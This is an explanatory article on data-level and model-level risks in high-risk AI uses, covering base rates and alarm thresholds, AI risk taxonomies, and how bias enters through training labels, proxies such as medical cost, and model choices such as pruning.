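# Data-level and model-level risks in AI systems: bias, uncertainty and adversarial vulnerability in high-risk applications

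## What are data-level and model-level risks?

Data-level and model-level risks in artificial intelligence (AI) differ in where they arise. A data-level risk arises in the training data or in the data that the system receives in use. A model-level risk arises in the choice, training or behaviour of the model itself. Both terms belong to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. These risks matter most in high-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis or lending decisions, where errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

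Risk here means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the definitions in the AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), joins the same two factors. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, turn the combination into a sum over everything that could happen:

R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the size of the harm. A harm of 500 units with a probability of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a harm of one unit with a probability of 0.5. Calculating this sum requires knowing the probabilities. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out that harm often comes from unexpected conditions. They therefore define safety as reducing both the expected harm and the uncertainty about harms whose probability is unknown.

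### From data to decision

A system for detecting pneumonia is trained on past chest X-rays, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". People's judgements determine these labels. Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, reviewed recent systems and found that some research teams took their labels from diagnosis codes in hospital records, while others relied on doctors who read the images or on the clinical diagnosis. Two models described as detecting pneumonia can therefore learn to detect rather different things.

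Training comes next. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a training program adjusts them until the model's outputs lie as close as possible to the labels. In the notation of Varshney and Alemzadeh, the program minimises

R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(x_i), y_i)

where h is the model, x_i is one of the m X-rays, y_i is its label, and L is now a penalty for the gap between output and label. Statisticians call this average the "empirical risk". The name is unlucky, because the quantity measures distance from the labels and not injury to anyone. Unless the developers build in weights, a missed pneumonia and a needless alarm can carry the same penalty.

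Developers keep some of the labelled X-rays out of training and test the finished model on them to see whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. Under the AI Act, training data are used to fit the model's parameters, validation data to tune the settings that training does not change, and testing data to check the system independently, while input data are what the system receives in use. A good result on the held-out X-rays supports confidence only about patients similar to those in the held-out set. This limit matters because many of the pneumonia studies that Zhu and colleagues list included no external validation, which is a test on data from a separate source.

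The model gives each new X-ray a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the image resembles the pneumonia cases in the training data. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system raises an alarm and decide what happens when it does. For example, a radiologist might read the image sooner.

Four numbers describe how accurate such alarms are in practice. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of patients who are ill. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of ill patients for whom the system raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients for whom it raises one, though medical papers usually report its complement, specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. A busy radiologist notices this last number because it determines how often an alarm is worth the interruption.

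The threshold affects all of these except the base rate. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, ran one AI system on a year of chest X-rays from a university hospital. For comparison, a radiologist read 200 of the outpatient images and found signs suspicious for pneumonia in 47. The table below shows the system's results on those 200 images at three thresholds; the last column is calculated from the counts.

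| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 (the vendor's default) | 53% | 13% | 56% |
| 0.090 | 81% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.044 | 98% | 71% | 30% |

Every row describes the same model, with the same training and data, but it flagged 70% of that year's 3,619 outpatient X-rays at the lowest threshold and 18% at the vendor's setting. The detection rates are imprecise because only 47 images were suspicious (the 53% could be anything from 39% to 68%), but lowering the threshold clearly reduces misses and increases false alarms.

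### The triage example

Suppose a model checks the chest X-rays of 10,000 patients in two groups for signs of pneumonia. Group A is larger, but pneumonia is twice as common in group B.

| Invented counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Ill | 800 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Ill, with an alarm | 640 | 320 |
| Ill, without an alarm | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy, with an alarm | 640 | 320 |
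| Healthy, without an alarm | 6,560 | 1,280 |

In each group, the model detects 80% of the people who are ill, and half its alarms are correct. Both rates are realistic. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with two young radiologists, who detected 81% and 83% of all abnormalities. The AI system detected 97% but raised many more false alarms. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of systems that detect bleeding in the brain, between 50% and 61% of alarms were correct among unselected emergency patients.

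The false alarm rates of the invented model are not equal. In group A it raises an alarm for 640 of 7,200 healthy patients, or 8.9%; in group B for 320 of 1,600, or 20%. A healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, although the model looks even-handed on the other two measures. The reason lies in how the four numbers hang together. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

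share of alarms that are right = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

For group A this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08), and for group B 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), so half of the alarms are correct in both groups. Because a larger share of group B is ill, its alarms can be correct just as often even though the model wrongly flags a larger share of its healthy people. The formula also explains why a model's alarms can be less reliable in a new setting. If group A's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same in a screening programme where only 1% of people are ill, one alarm in twelve would be correct.

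Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, shows almost none of this. The hypothetical model is right about 8,800 of the 10,000 patients, or 88%. A program that never raised an alarm would also be right about 88% of patients, because 88% of them are healthy, but it would miss all 1,200 who are ill.

### The seven risks of Zhang and colleagues

Quite different faults could cause the invented model to miss the 240 ill patients. In *Towards risk-aware artificial intelligence and machine learning systems*, an overview in the journal *Decision Support Systems*, Zhang, Chan, Yan and Bose (2022) divide the possible faults into data-level risks (data bias, dataset shift, out-of-domain data and adversarial attacks) and model-level risks (model bias, misspecification and uncertainty).

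Bias is systematic error that disadvantages a group of people, and data bias is bias that comes from the training data. The training set may hold too few X-rays from group B, or its labels may be wrong more often for group B's patients. Dataset shift occurs when the data a system receives in use have a different distribution from the training data, for example because the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or an epidemic doubles the base rate. Out-of-domain data, more commonly called out-of-distribution inputs, are single inputs unlike anything the training data represent, such as a child's X-ray in a system trained on adults' X-rays. One such image can arrive while the other patients still resemble those in the training data, so it does not necessarily mean there is dataset shift.

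Unlike these three, adversarial attacks are deliberate. An attacker may alter an input so that the model errs, creating an adversarial example, or corrupt the training data to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing attacks and defences, describes poisoned records as shifting the model's decision boundary, the line that separates one answer from another.

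At the model level, model bias is also a systematic error, but it comes from how the model is designed or trained. In the triage example, a training program that minimises the average error over all patients gives group A four times the weight of group B because group A is four times as large. The resulting model may serve the smaller group worse even if every label is correct. Misspecification is a mismatch between the form or objective of the model and the real relationship it should capture. If two faint signs on an X-ray are harmless separately but alarming together, a model that can only add up separate signs will get such patients wrong however many examples it receives. Uncertainty, the last of the seven, is doubt about an output. It becomes a risk when the user cannot see it, because a score of 0.6 looks the same whether the model was trained on thousands of similar X-rays or none.

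Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project that had several of these problems. IBM wanted to predict which of its employees would resign within six months. Some of the best predictors reflected contract clauses that required people to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. The pattern was real in the old records but would not hold in future, which would lead to dataset shift. The researchers also discuss an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion and resembles no one in the data. The prediction for such a person depends almost entirely on assumptions built into the model.

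That employee fits two categories in the taxonomy. Someone inspecting the data would call the record an out-of-domain input, while someone inspecting the model would call it a case of uncertainty. A team that counted these as separate risks would count the same danger twice. Banerjee and Raju split risk among datasets, hardware and models, and their caveats about that split apply here too. They offer it as a working allocation for diagnosis, do not claim that the parts are causally independent, and deny that anyone can identify the source of a system's risk from its behaviour alone. A radiologist who sees that the invented model has missed a patient from group B cannot tell from the miss whether scarce examples, a new machine or the averaging in training caused it.

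*Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of how financial organisations manage AI risk, makes a different criticism, that Zhang and colleagues concentrate on first-order technical risks and neglect wider ethical ones. The description is fair, since a hospital could address all seven risks on the list and still not have settled whether patients should know that software ranked them, or who is responsible for a missed diagnosis. But the omission is a less serious objection to the list, because an engineer who has to find out why a model fails still needs a list of technical faults.

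### Two meanings of "level"

The word "level" can be confusing because it refers to the part of the system where a risk arises in "data-level risk", but to how serious the risk is in "a high level of risk". The AI Act sorts risks by seriousness into four tiers, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page gives examples of each. The top tier is unacceptable risk, and the Act bans practices that pose it, such as social scoring; the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine such practices. Uses that are high-risk under the Act, such as disease diagnosis, must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must meet transparency requirements, and the Act sets no requirements for minimal-risk systems such as spam filters and video games.

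These tiers depend on what a system is used for, not on the quality of its training data. A model that diagnoses disease stays in the same tier even if its training data are excellent. Film recommendation is near the bottom. ABC News's *The European Union's world-first artificial intelligence rules are officially taking effect* gives content recommendation as an example of low risk, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions among the applications that pose no particular risk.

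If dataset shift affects both a film recommender and the hospital triage system, and each misses one in five of the items it should flag, the recommender's users never hear of some films they would have enjoyed, while 240 hospital patients have pneumonia that is treated late or not at all. The probabilities in the sum that defines R are similar in the two cases, but the harms differ greatly. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm, and so as a safety matter, only if its severity exceeds some threshold. They place medical treatment above that threshold and media recommendation below it.

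The line is harder to draw than the film example suggests. Varshney and Alemzadeh also place below it an algorithm that shows someone an advertisement for a worse-paid job, reasoning that any damage to the person's life is delayed and hypothetical. But small losses across millions of people can add up to a large expected harm, and the AI Act classifies recruitment, a related use, as high-risk.

Both senses of "level" are necessary. A hospital that knows only that its system is high-risk under the AI Act knows it must take care, but not where to look for faults. An engineer with a list of faults also needs to know how serious each one is to decide which to address first. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) combines both senses. The tier determines which systems fall under the Act's strict requirements, and the researchers extracted 40 separate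 sources of risk from the text of those requirements, including unrepresentative data, data poisoning and lack of robustness.

Even within one tier, the severity of an error depends on how the system is used. If the hospital in the triage example uses the alarms only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a missed patient waits some hours longer. If it instead sends home everyone without an alarm, the same miss can be fatal, so the risk is far greater even though the data, the model and all the counts are the same.

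## How do AI risk taxonomies draw their categories?

Zhang and colleagues sort AI risks by the part of the system where they arise, which is only one of many ways to classify them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* and found most of them incomplete. The average framework covers eight of the repository's 24 kinds of risk. Frameworks can also use the same word for different things. "Privacy" concerns a model that leaks its training data in one framework and freedom from government surveillance in another.

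How a fault is classified depends on how the taxonomy draws its categories. The invented model in the triage example detects 80% of the ill in both groups. Suppose another hospital's model misses illness more often in group B than in group A, chiefly because few of its training X-rays came from group B. Zhang and colleagues would classify this as data bias. Other taxonomies use different principles. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) lists technical sources of risk. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue, which groups risks by the stage at which they originate. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) traces a path from faults inside a system to harm outside it. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk twice, by its cause and by the domain of the harm.

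| Taxonomy | What the categories follow | Labels that fit the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Steimers and Schneider | Technical source | Fairness |
| Bagehorn and colleagues | Stage of origin | Unrepresentative data; poor model accuracy; decision bias |
| Tan and colleagues | Path from fault to harm | Training and validation data risk, leading to discrimination risk and safety risk |
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause; domain of harm | Unintentional; unequal performance across groups, or lack of capability or robustness |

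### Sources and stages

Steimers and Schneider, writing from the field of occupational safety, divide eight sources of risk into two groups. Fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control are ethical aspects. The other five affect reliability and robustness: the complexity of the task and its environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. The taxonomy has no separate category for data or models. It places data quality under task complexity, because training data in machine learning serve much of the purpose of a written specification.

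The shortage of X-rays from group B therefore falls under both fairness, which covers the unequal result, and task complexity, which covers its cause. Steimers and Schneider classify fairness as ethical but concede that one could dispute this, since measures that make a system fairer also make it more robust. They reason that fairness is more an ethical question during risk assessment, and that only the countermeasures overlap with the technical block. This placement is sensible for an assessor who must first notice that one group fares worse, but an engineer who wants to know why will also need the task complexity entry.

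The scheme is more useful than a split between data and model when the problem is the task itself. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must never grab a person. A developer can train it to recognise people, who vary endlessly, or let it grip only certain workpieces, which a specification can describe completely. Both designs meet the requirement, but the second is far easier to make safe. Someone who looked only for faults in the data and the model might collect more pictures of people and never think of changing the task.

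IBM's catalogue has four categories: training data, inference (running the finished model on an input), output, and non-technical risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists a fifth, for the risks of agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own. The fault in the hospital's model falls into several categories. "Unrepresentative data" describes its origin, "poor model accuracy" describes what happens when the model runs, and "decision bias" describes the result for patients. If the hospital's test set also held few X-rays from group B, the non-technical risk "unrepresentative risk testing" applies as well.

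This is useful to a large organisation because the people who buy data, run the model and approve the tests each find an entry that concerns them. But anyone who adds up the entries will count one danger three or four times. The catalogue also does not cleanly separate data risks from model risks. Bagehorn and colleagues name both biases in the data and their amplification in training as possible causes of decision bias.

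### Causes and harms

Tan and colleagues distinguish first-order risks, which come from choices in a system's conception, design and implementation, from second-order risks, which arise when those choices affect the world. They describe nine first-order risks, including those from training data, the algorithm, misapplication (use the makers did not intend), difficulty controlling the system, and new behaviour it acquires after deployment. Second-order risks include safety, discrimination, security, privacy, environmental damage and harm to the organisation itself.

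In the hospital, too few X-rays from group B lead to missed illness, which is both unequal treatment and a physical danger. A list that contained only "data bias" or only "discrimination" would miss part of that path. To save work, Tan and colleagues let an assessor drop a second-order risk if the system is not vulnerable to the first-order risk associated with it. But an assessor who had checked only the training data would drop discrimination too early, because by their own account it can also come from police who feed celebrity photographs into a face recognition system in place of the suspect's, from too little testing, or from code that picks the highest-scoring crop of an image.

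Slattery and colleagues classify causes and harms separately because the frameworks they collected mostly dealt with one or the other, and attempts to merge them failed. Their causal taxonomy classifies risks by who or what caused them (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk occurred before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy has seven domains, from discrimination and toxicity to AI system safety, divided into 24 subdomains.

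The fault in the hospital example is clearly unintentional, but the other two causal labels depend on which event one emphasizes. Someone who emphasizes the missed diagnosis will name the AI system as the cause and place the risk after deployment, while someone who emphasizes the choice of training X-rays will name a human and place it before. The domain label "unequal performance across groups" fits better and describes what went wrong, but its definition includes both design decisions and biased training data, so an engineer would still have to find out where the fault arose.

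Real incidents show the same difficulty on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, includes an automatic classification of 988 incidents by these taxonomies. It places 958 (97%) after deployment. This is unsurprising, because reports usually follow harm, and the harm may stem from a mistake in data collection made years earlier. The timing label records when the harm occurred, which gives developers very little help in finding its cause.

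### How researchers built and tested the categories

Tan and colleagues started from known harms of algorithms, added risks from software engineering and research on machine learning, and filled gaps using news reports and their own professional experience. IBM drew on earlier research, real cases and experts. Neither paper reports testing whether the categories are complete or whether different users would apply them the same way.

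Steimers and Schneider did test their list of risk sources for completeness. They first compared it with research on quality assurance and the requirements in the draft AI Act, and it seemed complete. Then they checked it against fatal accidents, citing news reports about a Tesla and a self-driving Uber car. They reasoned that an assessor working through the list should have had to deal with every technical deficiency that the later investigations found. The list failed this test because some accidents originated in weak hardware, which was not on it, so they added hardware as a source.

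Hardware belongs in the taxonomy because AI models move far more data and do far more arithmetic than ordinary software, which gives a faulty component more chances to cause a failure. Training and use also tend to happen on different machines, and a fault in either can corrupt the result. However, some studies suggest that redundancy inside a model can reduce the damage from brief memory errors, although Steimers and Schneider consider the size of this effect hard to predict.

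This was a good test because the list could have failed it, but it was limited. Car crashes can reveal a missing technical source but probably not a missing kind of unfairness. The researchers also do not report testing the amended list on a new set of accidents.

Slattery and colleagues worked from texts rather than accidents. They extracted 1,725 risks from the frameworks and tried to sort them into two existing taxonomies, changing the categories when risks did not fit. For causes, they started with Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which separated dangers by timing and by whether they came from outside or inside the AI system. Over three rounds of coding, they revised it into the present scheme of entity, intent and timing. For domains, they started with six areas that Weidinger and colleagues had defined for language models in 2022. Many risks did not fit, especially failures of the system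 itself, security weaknesses and governance failures, so Slattery's team added subdomains and a seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The coders could place 87% of the risks in a domain. Most of the rest were too vague or were not risks by the team's definition, such as an entry that read "Governance - Regulation" and did not explain how regulation was a danger. A scheme that fits most of 1,500 entries is unlikely to have large gaps in the area those entries cover. But the coders kept to the wording of their sources, so their finding that 62% of risks occur after deployment and 13% before describes what the literature discusses, which may differ a good deal from what happens.

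### Do two people choose the same label?

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from 2025 into nine threat domains, with none left over. Huwyler calls this empirical validation, but full coverage doesn't show that the categories are well drawn, since a single category for all AI problems would also achieve it. A taxonomy is also unreliable if two people put the same risk in different categories, and Huwyler does not report how often coders agreed.

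There is little evidence on how reliably people can sort risks into these categories. Slattery and colleagues measured agreement on which documents to include, and two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 in a trial round. But one reviewer coded the risks, discussing cases with the team where necessary. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users can sort new risks consistently.

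*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how consistently risks can be sorted into the repository's seven domains. When the language model GPT-4o sorted risks from an earlier version of the repository, its choice of domain matched the human coding in 83% of cases. On a separate sample of 50 risks from documents written by developers, it matched manual labels in 84%, though with so few cases the true rate could lie anywhere between about 71% and 92%. These figures don't measure how often two people would agree. Agreement on the 24 subdomains would presumably be lower.

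The mismatches arise partly because the categories overlap. One concerns a risk worded almost exactly as Tan and colleagues define misapplication, the harm that even an ideal system can do when people use it for something its makers did not intend. GPT-4o classified the risk as malicious use, while the human coders had classified it as AI system safety. Neither category fits the example that Tan and colleagues give, a driver who takes both hands off the wheel of a semi-autonomous car, because it involves no malice and no defect in the system. The subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" seems to fit better.

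Analysts could disagree in the same way about how to classify unequal detection in a hospital. In the AI Incident Database, "lack of capability or robustness" is the most common subdomain, with 253 incidents. If an analyst filed the hospital's fault there, it would sit among many other kinds of failure, and a regulator who searched the discrimination domain would not find it.

### What developers write and what goes wrong

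Researchers can also use taxonomies to compare the risks people worry about with what happens. Rao and colleagues examined model cards, in which developers describe their models, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In July 2024 they found 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. Most of those sections still contained the empty template, and only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had substantive content about risks. After removing copies and near-copies, the researchers had a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks.

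The comparison was between the full set of 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
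| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Malicious use makes up a smaller share of developers' mentions than of real incidents, and its shortfall is by far the largest of any domain. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning that Rao and colleagues quote from a model card is that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which describes a property of the model but not how criminals could use it. Researchers cover malicious use better, at 17% of the risks in the repository, but misinformation worse, at 6%.

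The two domains that developers write about most account for half of the incidents, so their focus is not simply misplaced. Neither column is a neutral measure, though. The card count includes copied text, so a paragraph about bias is counted again each time somebody pastes it into a new card. Language models dominate the website, so the cards provide little evidence about medical imaging. Incidents reach the database through news reports, which favour harms that are easy to see, such as deepfake scams. If a model misses pneumonia slightly more often in one group, each missed case looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the groups. Huwyler suspects that low counts for bias and gradual loss of accuracy also reflect under-reporting, because companies often do not disclose such failures.

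### Outside the data and the model

The deepfake fraud cases point to a weakness in any taxonomy that covers only data-level and model-level risks. The harm came from how people used the video model, which may have worked perfectly, with nothing wrong in its training data.

Some failures arise between components that each work correctly on their own. Before an X-ray reaches a model, other software resizes and compresses it. If that software blurs the images from one ward, the system will miss sick patients there even though the training data are good and the model is correct. Tan and colleagues classify such preprocessing as a design risk and programming errors as an implementation risk. They warn that deep learning systems often fail silently, still producing answers despite a bug. Failures can also arise from interactions between several AI systems, a risk that Slattery and colleagues found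 in only 7% of frameworks.

IBM's catalogue also has an entry for over- and under-reliance, which covers both the radiologist who accepts a wrong output and the one who ignores a right one. Steimers and Schneider point out that human supervision does not automatically lower the risk from technical faults and can add new risks, since people need time to react and may misread the situation.

Supervision can matter more than the quality of a forecast. Tan and colleagues recount how a property company let an automated system buy more than 6,000 houses while its price forecasts were going wrong during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company lost over $420 million, while a competitor that kept people in charge of its system was relatively unharmed. The faulty forecasts were a case of dataset shift, but one company lost much more than the other because it had given its software more authority.

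Tan and colleagues note that a rule against biased systems will do little if engineers earn more for raising user engagement than for meeting the rule. The OECD's classification of AI systems can account for such incentives because it covers more than data and models. Golpayegani and colleagues list its five dimensions as people and planet, economic context, data, model, and task and output.

### The case for a short technical list

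A narrower list can suit some users better than the broadest one. Steimers and Schneider wanted to help people who must decide whether a particular machine is safe enough. They argue that existing laws state requirements too generally for that purpose, and that work on safety arguments for AI lacks a detailed list of concrete criteria. Someone assessing a robot can look for evidence on each of their eight technical sources of risk. The repository's 1,725 entries are poorly suited to this, and they include no estimates of likelihood or severity to show which to examine first. Slattery and colleagues themselves suggest that people in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics may be better off with a taxonomy made for it.

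Technical descriptions are also easier to check. In the model cards, Rao and colleagues found warnings ranging from "makes mistakes" to a statement that a model has trouble beyond 128 tokens (short pieces of text). A tester can check the token limit in minutes but has no way to test "makes mistakes". In the hospital example, "discrimination" correctly describes what happens to group B, but to start fixing it, somebody has to count the X-rays from group B in the training set and measure how many ill patients the model misses in each group.

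Tan and colleagues go further, arguing that second-order harms are often symptoms of problems in design and development, so fixing the technical fault will also reduce the harm. This is probably true of the hospital, but much less true of the deepfake scams, where fixing every defect in the video model might only improve the forgeries. A technical list of risks is therefore useful for systems that cause harm when they fail, as most medical and safety equipment does, but it is a poor guide to the harm caused by systems that work properly.

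## Does bias come from the data or from the model?

Zhang and colleagues list data bias and model bias as separate risks, which suggests that an engineer can trace a system's bias to one or the other. One way to try is to change either the data or the model and hold the other fixed. If researchers retrain the same kind of model on different labels and the gap between two groups narrows, the labels were responsible for at least that much of the gap. If they keep the data and alter the model, the model is responsible for any change in the gap. Researchers have found effects in both kinds of experiment.

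*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on this dispute, examines several cases and concludes that bias can arise in data gathering, but also in algorithm design and model building. It treats where bias arises and who is responsible for it as separate questions. For example, a developer who trains a model on somebody else's skewed records may have to answer for a bias that arose years earlier.

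### How bias enters through the data

Accurate training data can still lead to unfair results because they record existing inequalities. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, note that credit-scoring algorithms predict outcomes related to income and therefore absorb disparities in employment and pay. More data of the same kind will not remove this bias. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that developers often cannot obtain a perfectly balanced dataset when the inequality lies in society. For example, a bank has no repayment records for loans it never granted, whereas a hospital can collect more X-rays from an underrepresented group.

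Sampling is a separate problem. *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) cites research on collections of face photographs that consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, where models made far more errors on dark-skinned women. Having few examples of a group does more damage when the patterns a model must learn are different in that group. If pneumonia looks the same on everyone's X-rays, a model can learn the signs from the larger group and apply them to the smaller one. If the signs differ, the model has few examples of what illness looks like in the smaller group.

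Labels can also be wrong more often for one group. If doctors miss pneumonia more often in group B, the model learns to miss it too. This is hard to detect because the same doctors usually label the test set, so a model that repeats their mistakes will score well on it.

In other cases the label is correct but is only a proxy for what the user cares about. Police forces want to predict crime, for example, but their data contain only recorded crime, and police record more crime where they look harder. Hiring software has a similar weakness when it predicts supervisors' ratings, which the supervisors' prejudices may affect.

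Prejudiced decisions in the data do not necessarily produce a model with the same prejudice. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* holds that errors in the training data lead to an equally erroneous algorithm, but *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) describes an exception. Suppose that managers discriminate against Black applicants and hire only unusually strong ones. A model that learns to predict performance from the people hired will then associate being Black with good performance, and it will recommend more Black applicants than if the managers had been fair. This result comes from a theoretical model of discrimination, and it depends on the bias entering through who gets hired. If the managers also rated their Black employees unfairly, the labels would be biased as well and the effect could disappear.

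### When cost stood in for need

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

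Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used risk-scoring program at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the program's inputs, scores and objective, and could also see how ill each patient actually was.

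At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were more severe. To estimate how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

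The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to that of white patients.

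They tested this explanation by training three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
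| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the Black share. It changed the usual performance measures much less, so a developer who looked only at those would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

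Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected for the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but their reported p-value of 0.83 means the difference could easily be due to chance.

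Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the fault to the data. In their view, developers need better labels, not a new procedure for fitting the model. Yet the costs were recorded correctly, so checking the dataset for errors would not have revealed the problem. The mistake was choosing cost as the thing to predict, and that choice is part of setting the model's objective. The fault is therefore also a case of misspecification, which Zhang and colleagues place at the model level.

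### How bias enters through the model

After the data are fixed, developers still have many choices, including which objective to use. Minimising the average error, for example, favours the larger group.

The choice of features, the information a model may use, also affects bias, but leaving out race or sex rarely removes it. The cost software was biased even though it left out race, and Hooker notes that a model can often reconstruct such an attribute from correlated variables. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* recommends models simple enough that people can inspect them and remove features with no causal connection to the result, though it concedes that simple models are often less accurate.

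The threshold can also create a gap. Suppose pneumonia tends to produce fainter signs in group B, so many of its ill patients get middling scores. A low threshold would catch nearly every ill patient in both groups. If the hospital raised the threshold to reduce its radiologists' workload, most of the newly missed patients would come from group B, even though neither the data nor the scores had changed.

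Hooker argues from such choices that bias is more than a data problem. To repair a dataset by reweighting or resampling it, developers must know in advance which attributes cause the trouble, and they need reliable labels for those attributes and all their proxies. This is rarely feasible with millions of images or documents, and people may find questions about their race intrusive. The model is never neutral. The usual objectives reward only accuracy on the test set, so anything else people care about is left to chance. Hooker compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a larger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. Hooker also objects that people who build models can avoid responsibility by treating bias as somebody else's data problem.

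In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of a single design choice, compression. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on a phone or another small device, for example by pruning, which deletes the parameters with the smallest values. The researchers trained models to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Some models kept all their parameters, while others lost up to 99% of them during training. The researchers trained 30 models at each level of compression so that random variation in a single training run would not mislead them.

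Pruning 95% of the parameters reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it affected older people more. The error rate rose from 5.2% to about 6.2% for young people and from 5.7% to about 7.8% for older people, so the gap between them grew from 0.56 percentage points to about 1.5. Since the photographs were the same throughout, pruning must have caused the wider gap.

The paper also reports that pruning raised the rate at which models wrongly called men blond by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women. The larger figure deserves caution because the models seldom made this mistake with men to begin with. The rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women, so the gap in percentage points became slightly smaller. The age result is the better evidence that a model choice can widen a gap, although classifying hair colour is very different from medical diagnosis, where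 the size of the effect could be quite different.

Training length is another such choice. Hooker notes that models tend to learn rare and difficult cases late in training, so stopping early hurts those cases most. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study using the same collection of photographs, fits this account. It used long training times because these gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

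One could argue that pruning only amplified a pattern already in the data. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. Even the uncompressed models missed 63% of the blond men but only 19% of the blond women. Hooker largely accepts this argument, writing that models "amplify" biases in the training data and tracing several known cases to the under-representation of certain groups. If the data had been perfectly balanced, compression would presumably have had much less bias to amplify.

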